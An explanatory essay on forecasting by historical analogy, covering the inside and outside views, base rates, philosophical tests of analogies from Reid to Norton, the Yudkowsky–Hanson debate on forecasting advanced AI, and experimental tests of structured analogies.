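# Predicting the future from historical analogies, and where the method fails

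## What does it mean to forecast from history?

Forecasting from history means using the outcomes of past cases to estimate the outcome of one that is still open. An insurer does this when it sets a premium based on earlier customers' claims, and a builder does it when quoting a price based on the last few jobs. Governments and companies use the same reasoning to estimate when a new technology will arrive, how well it will work and how fast it will spread. Technology forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to identify the technologies that would matter most to its armed forces, according to *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of methods by the US National Research Council.

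Much of the argument about new technologies still relies on comparisons with older things. Writers have compared nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) with computers, and superhumans (machines or enhanced people far more able than anyone alive) with humans among chimpanzees. Whether such a comparison tells us anything depends partly on how the writer uses the past, which can be done in several quite different ways.

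### Four ways of using the past

A historical analogy is an argument that a new case (the target case) will turn out like a past one (the source case) because the two are alike in some respects. The textbook chapter *Forecasting by analogy* gives the common example of an appraiser who values a house by comparing its land, bedrooms and garage space with those of similar houses that have sold nearby. The simplest analogy uses only one source case, which makes it easy to produce, but a single case cannot show how much outcomes vary.

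A base rate is the frequency of an outcome within a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with the new one. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within three years, the base rate of closure is 30%, and a forecaster can apply that rate to the next restaurant without knowing anything else about it. But someone has to find many cases and decide which ones belong in the count.

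Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can do for a given price. Doubling every 18 months improves chips roughly a hundredfold in a decade, and companies used that figure to plan products for chips that did not exist yet.

A causal model describes what produces the outcome. The forecaster uses historical evidence to work out which factors matter and how much, then puts in the values expected for the new case. The National Research Council compares this to writing and solving the equations for a physical process.

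These methods can give very different answers about the same job. *Inside Outside View*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes someone who has a project due in 30 days and expects to complete 20% of it each day. Suppose the project is a report, and the writer does finish 20% on the first day. Extrapolating that trend gives five days in total. A similar report last spring took 12 days, so an analogy gives 12. But the writer finished every earlier project on their list just before its deadline, whatever the deadline was, so the base rate gives about 30 days.

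To build a causal model, the writer has to ask why the earlier reports took so long. Perhaps the drafting did take five days, but two colleagues then had to comment one after the other, and each needed a week. That gives a forecast of 19 days. Unlike the other methods, the model can also account for one of the colleagues being on leave and dropping out of the process, which lowers the forecast to 12 days.

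None of the four is always the right one to trust. There is some reason to take the base rate seriously here. LessWrong's entry on the *Outside View* gives the example of students in Japan who expected to finish their essays an average of 10 days before the deadline but actually finished 1 day before it. Still, the base rate would mislead if the client had, for the first time, offered a large bonus for early delivery, the analogy if last spring's report had recycled old text, and the trend if the writer had started with the easy parts.

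### The curriculum committee

Forecasters usually use a story about a school textbook to explain the difference between looking at a case itself and looking at similar past cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told it with Dan Lovallo in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the passage.

In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school course in judgment and decision making. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year the team had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, had tried out a few lessons, and felt it was making good progress. He asked each member to write down privately how many months the team would need to finish a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months.

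Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and how long they had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. He could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years, or one that had finished but taken more than ten. Kahneman asked whether anything made the present team better than the others. Fox said no, and that if anything he thought it was slightly below average in resources and potential.

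Nobody in the room challenged these figures, but the team set the forecast aside and went on working. It finished the textbook about eight years later, after Kahneman had left both the team and the country. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and the textbook was never used.

Fox's own written estimate was in the optimistic range. He knew the record of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast for this one until Kahneman asked. In a 2023 interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman called this "the same individual with two completely different views of the problem".

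Those two views are called the inside view and the outside view. The inside view is a forecast from the details and mechanisms of the case itself. The team projected from the number of chapters it had planned and the time the first two had taken. The outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases, setting aside the details of this one. For his second answer, Fox placed the project in a class of similar projects and forecast from their outcomes, without considering the outline, the finished chapters or the talent in the room.

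Kahneman gives three reasons why the inside view went so wrong. Two are specific to the project: the first chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team's commitment was probably at its peak. The third is more general. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with the bureaucracy held up the work, and no one could have put these in a plan. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the report in which Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky set out the distinction, makes the same point about a building site. The building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but there are many of them. With ten independent hazards, each with a one in ten chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A planner who considers the hazards one at a time will tend to dismiss every one of them. The completion times of past projects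 already include the delays from whatever went wrong, so a forecaster who uses them does not have to guess what will go wrong this time.

The story illustrates the outside view but is weak evidence for it. Fox was working from memory, and his sample was whatever teams he happened to know. Kahneman calls the close match between the forecast and the eight years "surely a fluke". He claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that an inside forecast is far off.

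Nor does a forecaster have to choose one view and discard the other. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving toward the expert's own estimate, but only as far as the expert's predictions deserve:

forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what actually happened. Suppose that novels of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. If the editor can correctly say which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky's rough conversion gives ρ = 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast becomes 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. An editor with no predictive skill would have a ρ of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this method to improve practice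 and noted that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" have since taken on other meanings. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people also use them to contrast, for example, one's own reasoning with a judgment that takes other people's opinions into account, and that some want to drop the terms. In the original sense, only the base rate is clearly an outside view. A causal model describes mechanisms, so it belongs with the inside view even when all its numbers come from history. Trends are harder to classify. The committee extrapolated from its first two chapters as part of its inside view, but forecasters who extend a long public series often call the result an outside view.

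### Why new technology is the hard case

Fox's task was easy in one respect, because other teams had written curricula from scratch and were clearly relevant comparisons. Many questions about technology lack such obvious comparisons. Kahneman and Tversky gave two examples from their own time: the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. They regarded such problems as essentially unique, with little or no record of similar cases, which leaves the expert with only the details of the case.

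Historical cases tend to be least helpful when forecasters need them most. A company building its tenth bridge can consult the nine earlier ones, and could probably make a decent guess without them. A government preparing for a machine that nobody has built has no experience of its own to draw on, so it needs guidance much more. But it also has far fewer similar cases to learn from, and less reason to think that the similarities it does find are the ones that matter.

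All four methods have this problem. Flyvbjerg (2006) strongly recommends the outside view for planning in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, but he concedes that a suitable class of past cases for base rates is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes without precedent. Trends depend on whatever was driving them. Moore's law held for nearly 50 years, then began to falter as transistors approached the size of a few atoms. Causal models need a theory, and the National Research Council points out that no one has a theory of social and economic change to build into them. It singles out nanometre-scale engineering as a field where sudden breaks make forecasting especially difficult. Analogies can always be found, but this doesn't make them reliable, because a determined writer can find some resemblance between almost any two things.

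Forecasters can sometimes get around a shortage of comparable cases by changing the question. Kahneman and Tversky observed that the cost of a novel product is hard to compare with the cost of anything else, but the percentage by which development projects exceed their budgets is easier to compare across technologies. Planners make similar mistakes even when their products differ. This approach helps with forecasting budgets and schedules, but much less with predicting how a new technology will affect the world once it works.

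### Two opposite errors

A forecast from history can go wrong by treating a new thing as a repetition. In 1892 the American Press Association invited 74 prominent Americans to describe the world of 1992. They expected people to travel mainly by railroad and pneumatic tube, and growing commerce to end war. None of them foresaw the computer, or broadcast radio and television. *Don’t Feel Bad If You Can’t Predict the Future*, a column in Communications of the ACM, retells this episode and traces bad forecasts to a single habit: "we assume a recurrence that will not happen".

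The opposite error is to treat a repetition as new, as the curriculum committee did. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* describes a strong tendency among decision makers to see their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Similarly, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reviewed several hundred forecasts in transport planning and found that none had used a reference class. He argues that most such projects are new only to the people carrying them out, as when a city builds its first metro after many other cities have built theirs.

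A forecaster who stays close to the average of past cases will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the few real exceptions will also predict many false ones. For a publisher assessing hundreds of novels, that is a decisive reason to stay close to the average. It is a weaker reason when there is only one case and the exceptional outcome would be enormous.

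People also disagree about which error is being made. In an email exchange about when advanced AI would arrive, Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that no past situation was similar enough to permit an outside view, and that people tend to pick analogies after deciding what the result should be. The economist Robin Hanson answered that even claims of uniqueness have a track record. One could collect past predictions of events supposedly unlike anything before, and count how many came true and how long they took, though neither of them had this data. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had invented this class with an answer already in mind, and that someone would still have to decide which predictions counted. The objection is reasonable, but it does not show that the event is unprecedented, and Hanson's count could still be informative if people with no stake in the question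 compiled it.

What must be true of a past case for it to count as evidence about a new one? And how accurate have forecasts from analogies, base rates and trends been when people checked them?

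## What makes one past case evidence about a new one?

In a historical analogy, a source case S resembles a target case T in certain known respects, and S had some further feature Q, so we conclude that T will have Q too, or something like it. Suppose a town built a bypass, and its main-street shops then lost a third of their trade. A second town of similar size is planning a bypass, and its shopkeepers expect the same loss. The first town is S, the second is T, and the loss of trade is Q.

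Good and bad analogies both have this form, so a forecaster needs another way to tell them apart. Logicians have rules for deductive arguments that apply to any subject, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reports that nobody has formulated an acceptable set of rules for analogies, or even a plausible candidate. Philosophers have instead tried to work out what a good analogy needs besides resemblance.

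### Reid's inhabited planets

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed setting out an analogy in a table, with one column for the source case and one for the target. Each row shows whether the two cases are alike in some respect, and each column shows how the features of one case are connected, for example whether one causes another.

In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes named three parts of a comparison between a past case (the source) and a new one (the target). The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not have. The outcome a forecaster wants to predict always starts out in the neutral analogy.

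The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants. The table sets out the argument with Mars as the target case.

| | Earth (source case) | Mars (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| | Gets its light from the sun | Gets its light from the sun |
| | Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| | Obeys the law of gravity | Obeys the law of gravity |
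| Negative analogy | Takes one year to orbit | Takes almost two years to orbit |
| Neutral analogy | Has a moon | Unknown in 1785 |
| | Has liquid water on its surface | Unknown in 1785 |
| Prediction | Supports life | May support life |

The count of four similarities against one difference means little. Every planet in the solar system, including Jupiter, shares all four similarities, so they cannot help anyone tell an inhabited planet from a barren one. The four are also not independent, because gravity keeps a planet in orbit around the sun. In 1877 astronomers discovered that Mars has two moons, which moved a row of the table from the neutral analogy to the positive. This fifth similarity was a reason to expect life on Mars only if Earth owes its life to its moon.

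Reid's argument is weak because he listed features of Earth and noted that Earth has life, without explaining how those features produce life. Sunlight certainly plays a part, but so do liquid water and a suitable temperature, and Reid knew very little about either on Mars. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill dismissed the argument because too many of the properties that might matter were unknown.

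Mill believed in counting similarities when people know both things well. He thought that if two plants agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they will agree in the next one is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. There is no fixed way to count properties, so the same two things can agree in nine out of ten or nine out of 50, depending on who draws up the list. The list is also not a random sample, because someone arguing for an analogy will look for similarities and a critic will look for differences.

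Some similarities between two cases are no evidence that the cases are alike in other ways. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", applied to swans, behaves logically like "has the same length as", applied to lines. Both relations hold in both directions, and if either holds between a first thing and a second, and between the second and a third, it also holds between the first and the third. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but no one would conclude from this that lines of the same length do too.

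Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable" to think the planets might have inhabitants. He also warned that people tend to see more similarity between things than there is. He gave the example of ancient anatomists, who got many details wrong because they seldom dissected human bodies and relied on four-legged animals instead. The philosopher Susan Stebbing later defended the argument about the planets as suggestive because its conclusion was so modest.

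Mill and Stebbing were partly judging different things. People can use an analogy to show that an idea deserves investigation or that it is probably true. Reid's argument may show that his idea deserves investigation. Forecasters usually need to show that an idea is probably true, and much of the philosophical work on analogy is not meant to provide that.

### Bartha's two conditions

The philosopher Paul Bartha starts with the relationships within each case rather than the similarities between cases. In his view, a good analogy has to meet two conditions. Within the past case, the known similarities to the new case must be clearly connected to the outcome, and no known difference between the cases should prevent the same connection from holding in the new one.

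Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns these conditions into a test. The first step is to identify the critical factors, the features that played an essential part in producing the outcome in the source, and the second is to look for each of them in the target. The analogy passes if at least one critical factor is known to be present in the target and none is known to be absent.

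In the first town, say, a large share of the shops' customers were drivers passing through. The bypass took those drivers away, and the shops found no one to replace them. A forecaster would ask who shops in the second town. If nearly all the customers are local residents, the analogy fails, even if the two towns have the same population, street plan and market day. If some are passing drivers, the analogy holds for now, and the forecaster next needs to find out whether the shops could replace them.

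Requiring the connection to be a known cause, as Hesse did, would make the test too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" he studied in the laboratory. Both gave light of the same color, moved swiftly along a crooked path, traveled through metals and melted them, and left a smell of sulfur. Metal points attracted the electrical fluid, so Franklin predicted that they would attract lightning too, and proposed an experiment to test this. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the 12 shared properties and attraction to metal points. Bartha accepts a strong correlation as a connection, along with causes, explanations and mathematical proofs.

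Franklin's similarities would be a remarkable coincidence if lightning and the electrical fluid were different things, so each one is evidence that the two are the same. Reid's list of similarities between Mars and Earth failed as evidence of life on Mars because Mars would have those features with or without life. Franklin did not have to understand electricity to make his inference, only to find similarities that would be unlikely without some common source.

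Bartha claims only that an analogy that passes his test has a conclusion worth investigating. This limit matters in forecasting because the test is easy to pass when little is known about the target. Reid's argument arguably passed in 1785, because sunlight is a critical factor for life on Earth, Mars has sunlight, and no one had yet shown that Mars lacked any other critical factor.

### Norton's objection

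John Norton, another philosopher of science, thinks the search for a general test is a mistake. *The Material Theory of Induction* starts with a simple form of the argument from a logic textbook by George Joyce, in which one thing is P, a second thing resembles it in being M, and so the second thing is also P. Joyce added that M and P must be causally connected. Norton replies that this condition still allows many famous mistakes. Living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but whales live underwater and breathe air. Sound waves and water waves need a medium to travel through, so nineteenth-century physicists concluded that light waves must have one too, which they called the ether. Physicists largely abandoned the idea after Einstein introduced relativity.

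Philosophers have responded to such failures by adding more conditions, and Norton expects they will always need another. He argues that an analogy is justified by a particular fact about both cases, which he calls the fact of the analogy, so judging an analogy means investigating that fact.

His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon in 1610. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the bright area. On Earth, the rising sun lights up mountain peaks while the plains below are still dark, so Galileo concluded that the points were peaks. Some were more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter ahead of the edge. He assumed that a ray of sunlight grazed the surface at the edge and continued straight to the peak, and used the geometry of triangles to calculate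 a height of about four miles, which is close to modern estimates.

Norton points out that Earth hardly matters to this argument, although it looks like a textbook analogy between Earth and the moon. Galileo could equally have described a person turning toward a lantern, whose nose catches the light before the rest of the face. The argument depends on the patterns on the moon being shadows, formed by light traveling in straight lines. Galileo took a risk in accepting this, because some other process might have produced the same patterns.

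Engineers treat analogies in a similar way. When hot gas flows through a cooler pipe, it loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. The Reynolds analogy, named after the engineer Osborne Reynolds, holds that the two losses happen by the same mechanism. In its exact form it is an equation:

f / 8 = St

Here f measures the loss of momentum and St the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers tested how far they could trust it by taking measurements, not by weighing the similarities between heat and momentum against the differences. They found that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids, and for any fluid that flows smoothly.

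Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal rule, and that when an analogy succeeds, people nearly always find a general fact behind it eventually. Galileo already knew how shadows work, but Bartha objects that the general fact is often what the investigator is hoping to discover, so it cannot justify the argument at the start.

One of Bartha's examples comes from mathematics. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given total edge length, the cube has the largest volume. To judge this guess, Bartha looks at the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y equals some constant c. The area is then x(c − x), which calculus shows is largest when x = c/2, so the sides are equal. The proof uses a formula for the perimeter, a formula for the area and a theorem about maximums.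 All three have counterparts for boxes, so the guess about cubes is a good one. We can see this without knowing the general theorem, which covers any number of dimensions.

Bartha's other example is an analogy that failed. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms might give off light the way a tuning fork gives off sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of light from hydrogen. They had no separate evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, but Bartha considers the idea reasonable for its time because nothing then known ruled it out.

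Bartha better describes the usual situation in forecasting new technologies, because anyone who had a well-supported fact covering both the old technology and the new one could forecast from that fact and would hardly need the analogy. But Norton is the better guide to how confident a forecaster should be. The tuning-fork analogy met Bartha's standard and was wrong, and two analogies that point to opposite conclusions can both meet it. Forecasters can't test an analogy by measuring the outcome, as the engineers did, because it hasn't happened yet, but they can often check whether the same cause is present in the new case. For example, before the second town's bypass opens, someone can ask customers on the main street where they live.

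An analogy proves its conclusion if the forecaster knows every factor that determines the outcome and the two cases match on all of them. The computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell give the example of a used car. If a buyer's valuation depends only on the car's year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history, then two cars that match on all of these must be worth the same to that buyer. Car dealers may come close to knowing every relevant factor. Medical researchers who test drugs on animals do not, and neither does anyone forecasting a technology that has yet to appear.

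### How people choose their analogies

The best-known psychological theory of how people draw analogies is Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) explains that people match the relations between things and pay less attention to what the things are like. For example, a wire does not look like a water pipe, but a difference in voltage drives a current through a wire much as a difference in pressure drives water through a pipe. In both cases, the difference equals the flow multiplied by a constant resistance. People prefer to match whole systems of connected relations, especially causal ones, over isolated facts. When part of the system is missing in the new case (the target), they fill it in from the familiar case (the source). Gentner calls the result a candidate inference, which still has to be checked against what is known about the target.

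A close structural match does not make an inference by analogy sound. Researchers have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars did, because ancient Mars was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so life was more likely on ancient Mars. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, the extra similarity weakens the case for life on present-day Mars.

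Surface similarity also affects which past cases come to mind. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to argue for a course of action using an analogy. Each scenario had the same underlying structure as an episode in a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants recalled the film and used it, compared with 30% when it did not. A forecaster who thinks of a precedent has therefore probably found one that resembles the new case on the surface, and may have missed others that share its structure. Surface and structural similarity often go together in everyday life, and experts are better at recalling cases that are alike only in structure, but neither fact helps much when a technology is too new to have experts.

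### Birds and flying machines

Birds fly by flapping their wings, so some early inventors built flying machines with flapping wings, which did not fly. Yudkowsky used this example in 2008 to argue that reasoning from resemblance is a very weak form of understanding. The Wright brothers had looked at birds, but he was fairly confident that their final calculations did not mention birds. Their plane's wings held it up by pushing air downward, and would have done so even if no bird had ever existed.

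Yudkowsky recommended asking how shocked one would be entitled to feel if a prediction failed. Astronomers can calculate where Mercury will be next July from a theory confirmed to many decimal places, so they would be entitled to astonishment if it turned up in the orbit of Mars. Someone who predicts that house prices will rise next year because they have not fallen for 20 years should not be astonished if the prediction fails. Yudkowsky thought most arguments from resemblance were like the one about house prices. He made exceptions for very simple cases, such as crossing a river on a log because another log worked last time, and for mathematics, where people can then prove what an analogy suggested.

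Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people had argued that a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, would become intelligent because the brain is also made of connected units. Yudkowsky replied that earthworms have neurons too, so this similarity isn't enough to predict intelligence. He thought someone who wants to build an intelligent machine should be able to explain how it will work without mentioning the brain, just as an engineer can explain how a chip adds numbers without mentioning an abacus.

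Neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems. The old argument was still weak, since it would have applied equally to many networks that could do very little. A prediction can come true even when the analogy offered for it is poor. But the resemblance may have been deeper than it seemed, because brains and neural networks both learn by changing the strength of the connections between their units.

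The bird example shows that the same past case can be good evidence for one conclusion and bad evidence for another. Birds and airplanes share a cause of flight, since the wings of both push air downward, so inventors were right to copy the wings. They went wrong in copying the flapping, which also drives a bird forward and which the Wright brothers replaced with propellers. Birds were also very strong evidence for a weaker conclusion, that something heavier than air can fly.

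Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2005 email exchange, made a more general version of this point in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008). He objected to dividing similarities into deep ones and surface ones, because every comparison keeps some details and leaves out others, and which are worth keeping depends on the question. A hammer's volume and mass matter when judging how hard it will be to carry, but its texture and color matter more when judging whether it would look good on a wall. A hammer and a mask with similar texture and color are therefore deeply alike as decorations, but only superficially alike as things to carry.

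Hanson used concepts from the study of economic growth to argue that the arrival of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to the future creation of machine minds. Yudkowsky thought that putting such different things in one category came close to assuming the conclusion. *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) asked how anyone knows which details to keep. Volume and mass are not quite enough even to judge whether a hammer is easy to carry, because a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is still a nuisance to carry. People realize that shape matters when they picture themselves trying to fit the object into a toolkit, so they reason about causes before they choose the category.

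He also contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock. We can observe that other people who drank it died, or we can know how a chemical in hemlock disrupts the connection between nerves and muscles and conclude that it will do so in Socrates, even if nobody has ever seen it happen. Hanson replied in the comments that people always have to use concepts formed from old things to understand new ones, and that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades.

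Hanson is right that no feature is deep in itself. But a feature is relevant to a forecast because it helps produce the outcome or reliably accompanies whatever does, so Yudkowsky is right that someone has to think about causes. Their positions are closer than the exchange suggests. They still disagree on the factual question of whether the processes behind past growth would also govern the creation of machine minds. Researchers have long tested growth economics, but they did so on human economies, so their tests don't settle this question.

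The simpler method works better than the hemlock example suggests. People knew that hemlock was deadly long before anyone could explain why, and they were right to expect it to kill Socrates because they had good reason to think that one human body works much like another. A forecaster needs grounds for believing that the past case and the new one share a cause, but can have strong grounds without fully understanding that cause.

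### Putting numbers on a shared cause

Simple arithmetic shows how much the belief in a shared cause matters. Let C stand for the claim that whatever produced the outcome in the source case is also at work in the target. In the example of the two towns, C is the claim that the second town's shops also depend on passing drivers. Suppose that if C is true, the probability that they will lose a lot of trade is 0.9. If it is false, they might still lose trade for other reasons, with a probability of 0.2. The forecast is then:

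P(Q) = P(C) × 0.9 + (1 − P(C)) × 0.2

If the forecaster is 80% sure that the cause is shared, the probability of a large loss is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the forecaster is 10% sure, it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, barely above the 0.2 that would apply if the cause were certainly absent. The number of similarities between the towns can affect the forecast only by changing P(C), the probability that the cause is shared.

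Whether a similarity does this depends on how much more common it is when the cause is shared. Suppose the forecaster starts out 10% sure of C, then learns that the second town's main street is lined with roadside cafés, as the first town's was. If 90% of towns that depend on passing drivers have such cafés, and only 30% of other towns do, the cafés are three times as likely if C is true. The odds on C rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%, and the forecast rises from 0.27 to about 0.38. If both towns also have an old church, a river and a Thursday market, but these are equally common in both kinds of town, they don't change the odds, and neither would 20 more similarities of this sort.

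Similarly, a disanalogy lowers the forecast if it lowers P(C). If drivers have nowhere to park on the second town's main street, they are less likely to stop there to shop, which lowers P(C) and therefore the forecast. A different style of town hall would not affect either.

The forecaster cannot get the other two numbers from a single past case. The first town's shops lost trade, but one town is not enough to show that nine in ten would. Estimating that figure, or the 0.2, requires either a good understanding of how the shops make their money or a record of many other towns. The analogy is useful only to the extent that the two figures differ. If main streets were losing trade almost everywhere, the 0.2 might really be 0.85, and even complete certainty that the cause is shared would then raise the forecast by only 0.05. The shopkeepers would have had almost as much reason to expect a bad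 year without hearing about the first town.

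## How accurate are forecasts by analogy, and what improves them?

Governments and companies base some very large decisions on analogies, but researchers have rarely checked how often the resulting forecasts come true. For *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) searched the academic literature and wrote to two mailing lists with more than 800 members, but found very little evidence. In one experiment, 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first thought about similar past tasks were less optimistic and twice as likely to finish within their own estimate. In a marketing study, a procedure that forecast sales from similar past promotions did no better than an expert buyer.

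### Eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong therefore ran their own test. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts and disguised most of them so experts would not recognize them. In one, nurses threatened more strikes after other hospital staff won large raises. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbor's new dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes, and random guesses would have been right 28% of the time on average.

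Some of the experts chose the outcome they expected. Others followed a procedure that Green and Armstrong call structured analogies. These experts described as many similar past cases as they could, listed the similarities and differences, and rated each case's similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10. They also marked which outcome on the list was closest to how each case had ended. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast.

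One expert, for example, compared a hostile bid for a telecommunications company with three mergers and takeovers known from personal or family experience. The expert rated a bank takeover 8 for similarity, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3. The bank takeover had ended much like the option in which the buyer succeeds at about its original price, so that option became the forecast.

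The published article, Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), reports that unaided experts' forecasts were right 32% of the time and forecasts from structured analogies 46%. The working paper gives the results and the number of forecasts for each conflict.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications takeover | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
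| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| Sports players' pay | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Investment in new factories | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
| New way of selling appliances | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
| Dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

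Analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, although by eight percentage points or less in three of those seven. Neither method was useful for the takeover, where only one of the 20 forecasts was right.

The comparison is not quite fair, because 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts came from experts who had been asked for analogies but could not think of any. In the dam dispute, which shows the largest gain, all eight unaided forecasts came from such experts, so the comparison there is between experts who knew of a similar case and experts who did not. Counting all 44 in their original group would lower the figure for structured analogies to roughly 42%. That is still well above 32%, so the method probably helped.

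A single analogy helped very little. Experts who could think of none were right 34% of the time, those with one 38%, and those with two or more 56%. Forecasts were also more accurate when the expert or someone close to them had lived through the past case (49%) than when the expert knew it only from other people's accounts (37%). Experts who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one did best, and were right 60% of the time.

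That 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, about three for each conflict. Even if the forecasts were independent, the true figure could easily be between 40% and 80%. People who can recall several relevant cases may also know more about the subject, in which case asking everyone else for a second analogy would improve accuracy less than this result implies. General experience does not explain the result, though, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

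Forecasts also seem to have been more accurate when the researchers used a rule to derive them from the experts' analogies than when the experts made the final prediction themselves. Experts who made their own predictions after listing their analogies were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases their predictions contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of those predictions were correct, while the researchers' rule would have got 45% right. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all of an expert's analogies, such as choosing the outcome most of them supported, but these were right only 39% or 40% of the time. So a second or third analogy may help mainly by giving the expert a better chance of finding a close match.

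### Later tests

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested analogies on questions closer to technology. A government in the European Union had offered students up to €400 toward a laptop, and parents internet safety training and two months of broadband. The researchers asked 55 experts to estimate five results, including what share of students would buy a laptop (87% did) and what share of parents would take the broadband (15% did).

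Twenty experts made unaided estimates, and another 20 listed and rated analogies before forecasting. The analogy users' average error was 8.4% smaller, but they did worse on two of the five questions, the share of students buying laptops and the share of parents taking broadband. They could recall only about one analogy each.

Two other groups did better. Ten experts used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their error was 27% smaller than the unaided group's. Five experts who met over dinner, pooled their analogies and agreed on a forecast had an error 54.4% smaller.

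These differences may come more from the people than from the methods. In the first round of the Delphi method, the experts had not yet seen anyone else's answers, so they were also making unaided estimates. Yet the published figures imply that their average error was already about 20% smaller than the 20 unaided experts' error. Two groups using the same method therefore differed by more than twice the gain from analogies.

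In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission. Everyone correctly predicted that the probe would take close-up pictures and that it would not find water. The methods' results differed only on how much of the scientific program the mission would complete, a question with five ranges to choose from. Unaided students were right 22.6% of the time, students using analogies 27.3%, and small groups that pooled their analogies 57.1%. About 12 students were correct under each of the first two methods, out of slightly different totals. The same students used all three methods over about a week, so they had already considered the question twice before working in groups.

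In Green and Armstrong's test, experts who consulted others did no better than those who worked alone (42% of their forecasts were right, compared with 44%). The later groups may have had different results because they met for hours and compared analogies, while Green and Armstrong let each expert decide how to collaborate.

A 2018 review by Armstrong and Green, which Litsiou and colleagues cite, found that structured analogies reduced errors by 40% on average. The review drew on ten comparisons from just three studies, and Armstrong and Green had invented the method. The three tests described here cover 16 questions in total, whereas forecasting tournaments have scored people on hundreds of questions.

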